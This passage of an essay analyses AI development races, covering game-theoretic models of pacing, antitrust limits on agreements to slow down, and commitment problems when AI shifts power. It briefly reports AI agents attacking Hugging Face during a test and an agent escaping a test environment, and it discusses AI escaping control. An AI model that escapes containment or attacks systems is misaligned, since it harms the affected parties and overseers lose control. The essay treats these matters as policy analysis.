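The threat of permanent racing after any breach can also sustain pacing here. A company that breaks away gets 0.345 instead of 0.40, because its rival responds immediately, so it never builds a lead. If its progress stayed hidden for a time, it could build a lead before the rival responded.

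A threat deters only if the companies would carry it out. Fudenberg and Koh show that the companies would do so if the hazard can never exceed the upper cutoff, because a company facing a racing rival then has nothing to gain by slowing down. A constant hazard of 0.9 meets this condition, but a hazard that kept rising with the distance from safety would eventually exceed the cutoff.

Another weakness of the threat is that, after a breach, both companies would be better off returning to the safe speed than punishing each other forever. A company that expects its rival to forgive a breach has less reason to avoid one.

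Fudenberg and Koh also describe a milder arrangement. A company that falls behind races until it catches up, and the leader decides whether to wait. Once they are level, both return to the safe speed, and neither needs to remember who broke away first. This arrangement is an equilibrium whenever the hazard is at or above the lower cutoff.

Under this arrangement, companies that are level with each other and slightly above the safety threshold pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race, because the wait would be too long and too dangerous. With a constant hazard of 0.9, they won't wait if safety needs more than 0.12 units of time to catch up. Discounting alone reduces the value of a payoff by 31% over that short wait. In the model, companies that want to rely on restraint have to start before their systems get far ahead of safety.

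### What makes restraint easier

Both cutoffs fall as safety progress gets faster. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, they fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A constant hazard of 0.9 is then above both, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium. If g instead falls to 0.05, the cutoffs rise to 0.95 and 1.9. The same hazard is then below both, so pacing is no longer an equilibrium.

Faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, which by itself would encourage racing. But it lets the companies grow almost as fast as they would by racing, without any danger, and Fudenberg and Koh show that this second effect is stronger. Faster safety progress still can't guarantee restraint. If the hazard rises slowly enough in proportion to the distance from safety, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing company.

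Patience helps sustain pacing if the hazard rises during a race, because a patient company gives more weight to profits in the distant future, when a race would be most dangerous. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't affect whether pacing is an equilibrium.

A higher hazard also favours pacing, so a safety policy that lowers the hazard can lead companies to race. Suppose a new precaution lowers the constant hazard above the threshold from 0.9 to 0.4 but doesn't speed up safety research. Racing is now worth 0.417, more than the 0.40 from pacing. Companies that had been developing AI without danger would start to race, which would make an eventual catastrophe certain. They would accept this because they discount the future heavily and count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies also counted the harm to everyone else.

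Companies that cooperate may also take turns developing beyond the safety threshold, which is less safe than pacing. Both can earn more this way if the return on a company's own progress is greater than the discount rate and the hazard combined.

### Reaching the better equilibrium

Even if a cooperative equilibrium exists, rivals may not reach it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

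Their answers fit a stag hunt, but they are weak evidence that the companies are in one. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a pause by everyone, and neither man had to say whether he would still pause if he could get ahead by continuing while the others paused.

The model in *Racing to Ruin* shows how much restraint can depend on trust. Two companies develop AI until they decide to stop, and neither can restart. The danger comes only from further development, so it ends when both have stopped. If the hazard is greater than the rate at which further progress would raise profits, a company left alone in the race would stop. Either company can therefore end the race by stopping first, provided that the other immediately sees it stop and is rational.

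Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that news of a stop arrives late and that each company suspects the other of being a reckless type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in catastrophe. With moderate trust, stopping immediately and racing until catastrophe are both equilibria. An endless race between two rational companies becomes very unlikely only when trust is high. Suspicion that a rival is reckless can therefore lead to disaster even when each company would stop if the other did.

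Companies may also stop too late to avoid most of the danger. In one example from the same paper, two equally advanced companies can each raise their profits at a rate of 0.8 by developing further. The hazard starts at 0.2 and keeps rising. In one equilibrium, both companies stop when the hazard reaches 0.8, by which time there is a 78% chance that a catastrophe has happened. No equilibrium in this example keeps that chance below about 44%.

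*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues instead that the only equilibrium is for every developer to accelerate, even when developers take catastrophic risk into account. On this view, they see the loss of their market or sovereignty as certain and immediate, and catastrophe as uncertain and further away, so risk-averse developers try to avoid the certain loss first. This explains why a developer would race if its rivals were racing, but that is also true in a stag hunt, which has a cooperative equilibrium too. If its rivals had stopped, the developer would not face that loss. For racing to be the only equilibrium, the prize for breaking away from a pause must also be worth the danger.

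Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, played once. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries sabotage each other. Root assumes the order of the payoffs, so the result doesn't show whether the real payoffs have that order. The model does include an option that the other models leave out, holding a rival back instead of trying to outrun it.

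### When developers see little danger

A developer acts on the danger it perceives, which may differ greatly from the real danger. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, the low end of the range in the surveys that Gan cites, mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if a catastrophe is at least 19 times as bad as winning is good.

That ratio depends on whose losses the developer counts. Someone who counts the lives of everyone on Earth may consider a catastrophe hundreds of times as bad as winning is good. A company that counts only its profits can lose at most its existing business. If that business is worth $1 trillion and winning would add $4 trillion, the threshold is 80%. A leader who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing may also value winning very highly.

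Alexander Müller quotes an AI strategy memo in which the US Department of War states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't fully pursue the goals its makers intended. A government with this view is unlikely to be the first to slow down, though the memo doesn't show that the department would keep racing if China stopped.

Overconfidence can make a developer race when restraint would serve it better. Suppose winning is worth W, a catastrophe would be a loss of 9W, and the true chance of catastrophe is 20%, but a developer believes it is 5%. If its rival holds back, the developer expects to gain 0.5W by building alone, when its true expected result is a loss of W.

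Rivals also need to roughly agree about the danger. If one developer puts it at 20% and another at 5%, the first sees a stag hunt and the second sees a prisoner's dilemma, so the first can't count on the second's restraint. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the danger in the same way, and list differing perceptions among their model's limitations. With more developers, at least one is more likely to think the danger is small enough to race. The people who lead AI companies may also think the danger is smaller than most people do, since those who think it is very great have a strong reason not to start such a company.

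## The view that agreed restraint harms the public

An agreement to slow down can benefit every developer that signs it and still harm everyone else. Customers get better and cheaper AI partly because each company fears losing them to another. If the companies agree on a slower pace, they have less to fear, and their customers have no say in the agreement.

In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, the technology critic Doctorow (2026) argues that AI companies would welcome such a bargain because their customers can leave so easily. Makers of AI-powered gadgets told him at a trade show that they could change chatbot supplier with a click. A company that has just paid to train the best model can lose its customers when a rival releases a better one, and must then pay to train another. Doctorow says that antitrust law forbids the bargain and that customers could avoid its effects by switching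 to Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which he puts only four months behind the American leaders. He thinks warnings about superintelligence could persuade the government to permit the bargain and ban the Chinese models.

The companies would have this motive whether or not the danger was real, so the motive doesn't show that their warnings are false. Easy switching also makes the race less dangerous in Gan's model, because an early lead is worth less when customers can move to a later product. If a head start helped a developer half as much as Gan assumes in his main scenario, the chance that racing causes a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%.

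It is unclear how much customers would lose from a slower pace. In the same scenario, developers have 45% of their compute left to serve customers when they race, and about 87% under a common rule that allows at most a year's delay. Under the rule, customers would have more access to current AI but wait longer for the next generation. The model has no prices, so it can't show whether they would be better off.

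Gan's common rule also sets the pace that maximises the developers' joint profit, which may not be the best pace for the public. That pace could be too slow, because joint profit leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay, or too fast, because it also leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone except the developers.

### Protection for incumbents

Marc Andreessen made a version of the incumbency argument in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compared sincere campaigners for AI regulation to the Baptists who supported Prohibition, and companies that would profit from regulation to the bootleggers who sold illegal alcohol. He argued that the bootleggers usually get what they want.

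Andreessen later said that officials in the Biden administration had told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government", according to PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026). This is one participant's account of private meetings, and he invests in start-ups that such a policy would hurt. *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) discusses the same worry about a few developers dominating AI. Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, considers open-source AI critical for security, innovation and competition.

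Regulation can favour large companies even if nobody intends it to. An audit or a safety team costs much the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so it is a bigger burden for the smaller company. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, and few start-ups could afford that.

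A rule could apply only to the most capable systems, and Amodei's September 2026 proposal was to regulate "all US frontier AI companies". Such a rule would spare a small company until it became a serious rival, which is when established companies would most want protection from it. A common rule may also preserve the existing ranking, because the leader stays in front if every developer slows by the same amount.

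Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's own company is currently winning. He still agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the danger worse, and he considers the present race a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Legislation could meet that objection, but not Andreessen's.

In his proposal, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators a permanent place inside Anthropic and asked for limits shared by other developers and eventually by China. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) treats the promise as credible because it costs the company money and reduces its secrecy. The requested limits would bind Anthropic's competitors too.

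### Whether the market already rewards caution

In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), David Sacks, who chairs the US President's council of science and technology advisers, told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down without asking anyone's permission. He thinks their companies have ordinary business reasons to be careful, because they could owe enormous damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack, and customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. After that, Sacks argues, trading some of a model's power for reliability simply gives customers what they want.

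Il Foglio also questions whether anyone needs a global agreement to stop an agent from escaping a badly configured test environment. It recommends certified containment, rapid reporting of incidents and full civil liability for negligent releases. These remedies would leave companies free to compete on everything else, including speed.

Liability encourages caution best when the company can pay for the damage it causes. A company with assets of $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay for only a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. After a catastrophe that destroyed every developer's stake, there might be no company left to sue and no court to hear the case. Companies therefore have the weakest market incentive to prevent the disasters that most concern supporters of pacing.

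Sacks's advice also assumes that slowing down unilaterally would be enough. In Gan's model with three developers, one developer's restraint achieves less than a third of what a common rule would. Sacks counts only two companies at the frontier, so restraint by both might achieve much more. He writes that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is "for you to agree not to build it". But antitrust law might forbid the two leading competitors from making such an agreement.

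### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, so a company that decides by itself to slow down does not breach it. The Supreme Court has long held that the Act prohibits only unreasonable restraints, and the law firm Holland & Knight describes two ways courts decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

Courts treat some agreements as illegal "per se", without examining their effects. These include price fixing and competitors' agreements whose only purpose is to restrict output. For other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A pacing agreement limits how fast competitors improve their products, so a court could treat it as a restriction of output. Holland & Knight thinks that if a court applied the per se rule, even a compelling safety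 reason would be unlikely to save the agreement.

The rule of reason may not help much either. In 1978, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that engineers who competed on price would do inferior work and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, so competitors can't justify a restraint under the Act by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Developers who defended a pacing agreement by saying that competition makes AI unsafe would face the same difficulty.

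The government has also treated an agreement to slow innovation as an antitrust matter. In 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, partly by agreeing not to install new devices before a common date. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. Critics of pacing can cite the case as an example of competitors holding back progress at the public's expense. Supporters of pacing can reply that AI developers would be delaying a hazardous technology, not a remedy for a hazard as the carmakers did.

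Companies that jointly fund safety research while each sets its own timetable are in a much better legal position than companies that promise to slow down together. Holland & Knight also considers capability checkpoints, which fall legally in between. Under these, a model that could exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain rate would have to pass safety tests before its developer continued developing it.

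The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some joint projects partial protection. Courts must judge a qualifying research venture under the rule of reason, so they can't condemn it automatically. If the venture has notified the authorities, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of three times as much. The Act gives similar protection to organisations that write technical standards, but not to the companies that take part in those organisations.

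The Act's definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict what members research outside it. A shared laboratory for safety research could qualify, but its members' promise to limit their own capability research probably could not. Even a qualifying venture is not exempt, because a court may still find that it does more harm than good.

### The September lawsuit

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would reduce the value of a subscription.

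The complaint alleges that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded publicly. It traces the discussions to a statement that senior employees of several AI companies signed in July.

The plaintiffs object to a private agreement between competitors, and their lead lawyer argues that leaving safety to such agreements is itself dangerous. They don't object if a company slows down independently because it is worried about safety, Financial Express reported. They also don't object if the companies ask Congress or the White House for safety rules, or for an antitrust exemption covering particular safety discussions.

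To win, the plaintiffs would have to show that the companies had an agreement and that subscribers lost something as a result. Public support for a competitor's proposal is weaker evidence of an agreement than a promise to adopt a particular limit. The filing itself established neither point, and the companies did not immediately comment.

The concession about government action may have little practical effect. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley said he would oppose an antitrust exemption because large technology companies could use it to stifle competition.

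### Safety standards and an agreed speed

Amodei anticipated the legal problem and asked the government to mediate between developers or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption to start work. He also called for shared standards on safety, monitoring and models that act against their makers' intentions, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

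Both could be right, because they were talking about different kinds of cooperation. OpenAI can admit outside evaluators or publish its safety methods without a competitor's consent. Developers that want to agree on a cap on training compute have a much stronger reason to seek a waiver first.

The two kinds of cooperation also affect the public differently. If rivals agree only on the tests a system must pass, the first to pass them can release its product first, so competition rewards good safety work. An agreement on speed removes the reward for being first. Supporters of pacing want this, but it also removes some of the pressure on developers to improve their products.

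A demanding standard can also slow development, since a developer that fails the test has to wait. But a standard that doesn't limit speed may achieve less than it appears to. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive, racing developers respond by going faster, which cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk. Gan expects a similar problem with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

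### Openness in place of agreement

Gan also describes how developers could slow the race without agreeing on a speed. If they all published their capability findings immediately, they would build on the same knowledge and finish together, so the pace would depend on their average research effort.

Suppose one of three developers is considering extra research that would let it finish a month earlier if it kept the results to itself. As before, V is the amount by which a month's delay reduces the cumulative hazard, and r is how much value a payoff loses by arriving a month later.

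- **If it keeps the results secret**, it gains r by finishing a month earlier and has a better chance of winning the prize. It adds V/3 to the cumulative hazard.
- **If it publishes them**, everyone finishes a third of a month earlier, so it gains only r/3. It still adds V/3 to the hazard, and its chance of winning the prize doesn't change.

A developer that publishes therefore stops adding research when V/3 equals r/3, or V = r, the same condition as under a common rule. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe would again fall to 6%. Publication removes the contest for the prize and reduces each developer's share of the benefit from speed to match its share of the danger, so developers no longer have a reason to go faster than the group would choose.

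This is almost the opposite of Horowitz's argument for openness. He expects open-source AI to encourage innovation, while Gan's developers nearly stop capability research because none can profit from it more than its rivals. The two are not discussing quite the same thing, since a company that releases a finished model lets others use and adapt it but may keep secret the research it needs for the next one.

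Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of his ideal. They often come late, which gives the publisher a head start. In his main scenario, a developer four months ahead of two equal rivals has about a 40% chance of winning the prize instead of 33%. Companies also keep some research private and then gain by speeding it up. Finally, published findings reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. It also leaves out people who would use the findings to deliberately cause harm, because the catastrophe in the model comes from AI that escapes control.

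Openness would also need its own agreement. A developer that read everyone else's findings and withheld its own would get ahead, so each would be tempted to stop publishing. Partial disclosure doesn't solve this. *AI #196*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI has published figures on how its models' ability to predict text improved over time, asked other developers to do the same, and proposed the measure as a tool for pacing. Such figures can show how far a developer has come without giving its rivals the means to catch up.

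Nick Bostrom was less favourable to openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He worried that it would tighten the race by helping followers catch up. A developer with a 12-month lead can spend six months on safety tests and still finish first. If openness cuts its lead to three months, it will lose the race by running the same tests, so it may skip them.

Bostrom's argument applies when followers can catch up but someone can still win by finishing first. In Gan's ideal, nobody can get ahead, so skipping the tests brings no advantage. Late or incomplete openness could narrow the leader's margin while still rewarding whoever finishes first, which is closer to the situation that worried Bostrom. He was more favourable to openness that lets outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and examine its plans. A developer can allow that without publishing the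 research that keeps it ahead.

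## The objection that agreements fail when power is shifting

Two developers may be unable to make a lasting agreement even if both want restraint, trust each other's motives and can see each other's progress. The terms of an agreement reflect how strong each party is when it signs. If one party later becomes much stronger, it can demand better terms, and the other may have to accept them. A party that expects to become weaker therefore has a reason to act now, while it still has a good chance of winning.

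In the commitment problem, a party that is growing stronger would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and its rival would like to accept. But both know the promise will be worthless once the rising party dominates, as *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains on the political science blog Political Violence at a Glance.

### Why rivals miss a bargain that both prefer

War destroys part of what states are fighting over, so there should always be a peaceful division that leaves both sides better off than war would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to agree on such a division. One reason is that each side has secrets about its strength and an incentive to bluff. But even governments that know everything about each other can fail to agree if they can't trust each other to keep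 the bargain.

Fearon compares rival states to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can convincingly promise to leave the other alone. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate.

A shift in power creates the same difficulty even without a threat of surprise attack. In Fearon's account, a declining state goes to war because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" when its rival is stronger. This can happen even if neither state is greedy or mistaken about the other, and both agree completely on who is stronger now and who will be later.

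Fearon also thinks two states in a stag hunt could easily solve their problem by talking to each other. If he is right, governments that talk and still can't agree on restraint probably face some other obstacle, such as a commitment problem.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, two sides are dividing something worth 1 this year and 9 over all later years. Either can start an all-out contest, which destroys a fifth of the total and gives the winner everything that remains. The declining side would win a contest today with probability 0.6, so a contest is worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 to the declining side and 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 to the rising side. Both would do better with a peaceful division that gave the declining side 5.8 and the rising side 4.2.

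Next year the balance of power will shift, and the declining side's chance of winning will change to p.

1. By then only the 9 will be left, and a contest would reduce it to 7.2. A contest would be worth 7.2p to the declining side.
2. The rising side will have to offer only 7.2p to prevent a contest, so it will offer no more than that, whatever it promised earlier.
3. This year, the most the rising side can hand over is everything the year is worth, which is 1.

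Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 7.2p to the declining side. If p is below about 0.53, that is less than 4.8, and no payment this year is large enough to prevent a contest.

Suppose p will be 0.3. To give the declining side 5.8, the rising side would have to hand over all of this year's value and promise another 4.8 from later years. Once it was stronger, it would need to give only 2.16. The declining side knows this, so it starts the contest. The rising side's expected value is then 3.2, instead of the 4.2 it would have had by keeping its promise.

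The result depends on who sets the later terms. The example follows Fearon in assuming that the rising side does. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell (2006) has the declining side set them instead. That side offers its rival only what a contest would be worth to the rival and keeps the rest. This adds 1.8 to the value of waiting and lowers the threshold to about 0.28.

| Declining side's chance of winning after the shift | Most it can get by waiting if the rising side sets the later terms | Most it can get by waiting if it sets them itself |
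|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 5.32 | 7.12 |
| **50%** | 4.60 | 6.40 |
| **40%** | 3.88 | 5.68 |
| **30%** | 3.16 | 4.96 |
| **20%** | 2.44 | 4.24 |

A contest today is worth 4.8, so a fall from 60% to 50% is enough to cause one under Fearon's assumption but not under Powell's.

Under Powell's general rule, bargaining fails when power shifts by more than the surplus, which is what the two sides save by avoiding a contest. The surplus here is 2. A contest is worth 3.2 to the rising side today and will be worth 7.2(1 − p) after the shift. The increase exceeds this surplus when p is below 0.28.

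He shows that an advantage from striking first can have the same effect, because a side that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike. If a contest destroys a fifth of the total, no peaceful division is stable when a side's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it attacks first than if it is attacked first. A developer that could secretly break off a pause might gain an advantage of that size.

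### How AI could shift power

In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong, who also worked on *Racing to the Precipice*, explained how a small lead in AI could become a large military lead. They were concerned about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems and research speeds up dramatically. They did not expect drones and other automated weapons to upset the balance between leading powers, since a state that is slightly behind can still defend itself with older weapons.

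Suppose AI makes research ten times faster. A country that reaches this point six months before its rival will make as much progress in those six months as it would have made in five years at the old speed. If research keeps getting faster, a six-month lead will create an even larger gap. Shulman and Armstrong thought that a lead of many technological generations was much more likely to let a country safely disarm a nuclear rival than a lead of one generation.

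Capabilities are also hard to measure. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, points out that satellites can show the size of a data centre but not which algorithms it is running. Measurement is harder still when developers keep their best models for internal use, though spies inside a rival's project may help. Two governments that disagree about how strong each of them is will find it harder to agree on terms, and one may act to prevent a shift in power that isn't happening.

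*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contains opposing views on whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed is itself dangerous because rivals cut corners on safety. The commitment problem is another reason to doubt Kreps's remedy. A faster race could end the uncertainty sooner, but it could also make the shift in power more abrupt.

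The objection is strongest if the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain one above 50%. Such a country might outgrow the rest of the world economically, invent new weapons or become able to destroy its rivals' nuclear forces. Nobody could then make it honour earlier treaties. Its rivals might be glad to share in the wealth that superintelligence created, but they would depend entirely on the winner's goodwill.

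The threat of later punishment, which supports many other agreements, would also be weak. Shulman and Armstrong note that states can punish a breach of a nuclear treaty once they discover it, but a state that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might by then be strong enough to withstand any sanctions.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that nuclear deterrence won't carry over to AGI for a similar reason. Nuclear powers reached a stalemate because neither side could win a war. If the first state to build AGI can win outright, each state has a reason to release an unfinished and unsafe system before the other. The article calls this the "suicide region", because both governments know the danger but fear their rival's victory more.

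Acting first could therefore mean either racing or attacking. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider whether states might go to war to secure AGI's advantages for themselves or deny them to a rival. A declining state that could no longer catch up by racing would have only the motive of denial.

### Companies and states

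Companies can avoid much of the commitment problem because courts can enforce contracts. In the example, the rising company could sign a contract to pay its declining rival 4.8 out of its later profits. It would still want to pay less once it was stronger, but the rival could sue. The rival could therefore count on the money and would have no reason to start a contest.

An international court can rule against a powerful government but can't force it to comply. Other countries can punish it by cutting off trade or military cooperation. That may be enough to protect an ordinary treaty, but it would do little to restrain a state with a decisive advantage.

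In practice, companies are harder to bind than this contrast suggests. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two AI races, one between a few companies and one between two superpowers, and considers neither meaningfully regulated. He quotes Andy Hall's view that American industries regulate themselves effectively only when they have expert independent assessment, broad participation, a disadvantage for companies that stay out, and regulators, insurers or courts to back up the system. Ferguson found nothing comparable for AI. The American government's AI standards centre had a budget of $10 million, less than a top laboratory might pay one senior researcher.

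Courts also won't enforce a contract that breaks antitrust law, so American companies might need a waiver first. Even with a waiver, an American court would have little power over a developer in China, and a contract between companies wouldn't stop the American or Chinese government from starting its own project. If a company's AI became powerful enough to defy the state, courts couldn't enforce an order against it, just as they couldn't against a superpower.

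Leaders' personal interests can also undermine a deal. Powell shows that a governing faction may choose war over a settlement that is better for its country if winning would improve its chance of staying in power. A chief executive whose investors would replace him for slowing down could face a similar choice, and the companies would need to have a contract in place before he faced it.

### How large the shift would be

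One reply to the objection is that AI may not shift the balance of power enough to make agreements fail. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". AI could be an exception, but that argument depends on a forecast about automated research. If rivals can copy a leader's methods within a few months and research doesn't accelerate much, neither side may ever lose enough power to prefer a contest to an agreement.

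How large a shift must be to matter also depends on how destructive a contest would be. If the contest is an all-out race with a 75% chance of catastrophe, as in Gan's main scenario, it destroys three quarters of the total on average. The thresholds in the example then change, assuming that a later contest would be just as destructive.

| Share of the total that a contest destroys | Chance of winning after the shift below which the declining side acts first |
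|---|---|
| **One fifth** | 53% |
| **Half** | 44% |
| **Three quarters** | 22% |
| **Five sixths or more** | It never acts first |

A shared danger therefore makes agreements more robust, but only an extreme one eliminates the commitment problem. Even at a 75% risk, a side that expected its chance of winning to fall from 60% to 20% would do better to race now.

### How fast it would happen

A gradual shift leaves time to adjust the terms. Suppose every year is worth 1 and both sides value a payoff next year at nine tenths of the same payoff now, so the future is again worth 9. If the declining side's chance of winning falls from 60% to 30% in one year, it starts a contest. If the fall takes four years, passing through 53%, 46% and 38%, the rising side can prevent a contest by handing over between 88% and 98% of each year's value during the transition. After that, it has to hand over only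 24% a year.

The total decline is the same, but each year's payment has to make up for only part of it. An agreement that slowed AI development could therefore reduce the pressure to break the agreement, provided it also slowed the shift in power. It would have to begin before automated research accelerated, while the yearly shifts in power were still small.

A slow rivalry can also end in a contest if keeping up costs too much. Powell considers two patient states that must spend heavily on arms forever to deter each other. At least one of them prefers to fight if war would destroy a smaller share of their resources than they spend on arms. For example, at least one would fight if arms took a quarter of their resources and war would destroy only a fifth. An agreement that reduced the cost of keeping up would remove this reason to fight, even if it didn't affect the shift in power.

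### Whether rivals can bargain over the shift itself

The example assumes that neither side can prevent the change in power. But Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by limiting its own new strength, because this can prevent an attack. If the rising side in the example accepted a limit that kept its rival's chance of winning at 53%, it could give its rival enough to keep the peace and still have 5.2 for itself, compared with 3.2 from a contest.

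Pacing is a bargain of this kind, since it limits the source of future power as well as dividing the gains. It helps only if the limit is hard to reverse, because otherwise rivals would still have to trust a developer not to resume at full speed and pull ahead before they noticed.

Compensation creates another difficulty when it makes the recipient stronger. If a leading country gave its rival advanced chips in return for restraint, the rival could use them to overtake it. Powell discusses a similar problem with land. States can keep adjusting a border if each small concession changes the military balance only slightly, but a concession that includes a mountain pass may change it suddenly. If war destroys a fifth of the total, the balance has to shift suddenly by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain. A supply of chips just large enough to automate AI research might cause a shift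 of that size, whereas a smaller supply would not.

The superintelligence might also make a promise easier to keep. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests building a system that refuses to help its own country overpower others. A government that controlled such a system couldn't easily use it to break a promise. But its rivals would first have to make sure that the system would refuse and that the government couldn't retrain it.

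### Whether victory would be decisive

In the example, the winner of a contest takes everything that survives. If the loser kept some of it, starting a contest would be a much less attractive way to avoid decline. If the loser kept a quarter, the declining side would act first only if its later chance of winning were below 44%, instead of 53%. If the loser kept 40%, the threshold would be 19%.

Fearon himself doubts that AGI would allow one nuclear power to defeat another. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that the leading country would need either a first strike that destroyed almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. In a first strike, it would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles at the same time, and it could not test the whole operation in advance. For example, if a country had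 200 weapons and an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the attacker would have only a 13% chance of destroying them all.

As the danger grew, the defender could also build decoys, disconnect its weapons from computer networks or hide bombs in the attacker's country. New weapon designs would take time to put into use, because factories have to build the weapons and soldiers have to learn to use them. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival, just as American wealth doesn't make it safe to invade North Korea.

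This is a strong reply to the claim that a lead of a few months would bring world domination. It is weaker against the scenario Shulman and Armstrong describe, in which the leader is many generations ahead before the defender can adapt. Fearon accepts that an AI able to control people's minds would be an exception, though he considers this fanciful. His argument also doesn't apply to countries without nuclear weapons, or to companies, which can lose their markets without losing a war.

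Governments may act on the fear of a decisive advantage even if Fearon is right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what it can do. A government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent next year would have the same reason to attack this year whether or not it was right.

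## Whether an agreement can hold while power shifts

Rivals might avoid the commitment problem by bargaining over the shift in power itself. They could cap the capabilities that would make one of them stronger, or the leader could share enough technology to keep its rival competitive. In another proposal, rivals would deter a state from trying to break away by threatening to disable its project.

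### Limiting the sources of power

*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) tests Fearon's suggestion that a rising state could prevent a war by limiting its own strength. In the model, two states divide a territory in each of two rounds, and each state's share of a stock of weapons determines its chance of winning a war in the next round. If the states can bargain only over the territory, a large enough shift in power leads to war. If they can also bargain over the weapons, they never fight, however large or sudden the shift would otherwise have been. The rising state gives up in advance the weapons it would have used to demand better terms, so it doesn't have to promise restraint.

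For AI, the equivalent would be a cap on computing power or on the capability of the systems each side may build. France, West Germany and four neighbours did something similar in 1951 when they created the European Coal and Steel Community, which put two industries essential to war under a common authority. Chadefaux thinks this let the German economy grow without giving Germany a sudden advantage over France. The authority could fine members but couldn't physically force them to obey, so it protected them mainly by giving early warning. The case is weak evidence that such a body can keep the peace by itself, because American troops in West Germany were a stronger guarantee.

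A state that gives up cannons loses little except power, but one that accepts a cap on AI loses more, because the chips and models that strengthen an army also run businesses and help develop medicines. In the earlier example, the rising side was 2 better off accepting a limit than entering a contest, so it would refuse a limit that also took away more than 2 in other benefits.

Chadefaux finds that when the source of power is valuable in itself, war can also result from impatience. The rising state has to make concessions now and recovers them only later, as it grows, so a government that cares little about the future won't make them. He suspects that the most dangerous pairing is a declining autocracy and a rising democracy, because autocrats can usually be more patient. He admits, however, that nobody can observe patience directly.

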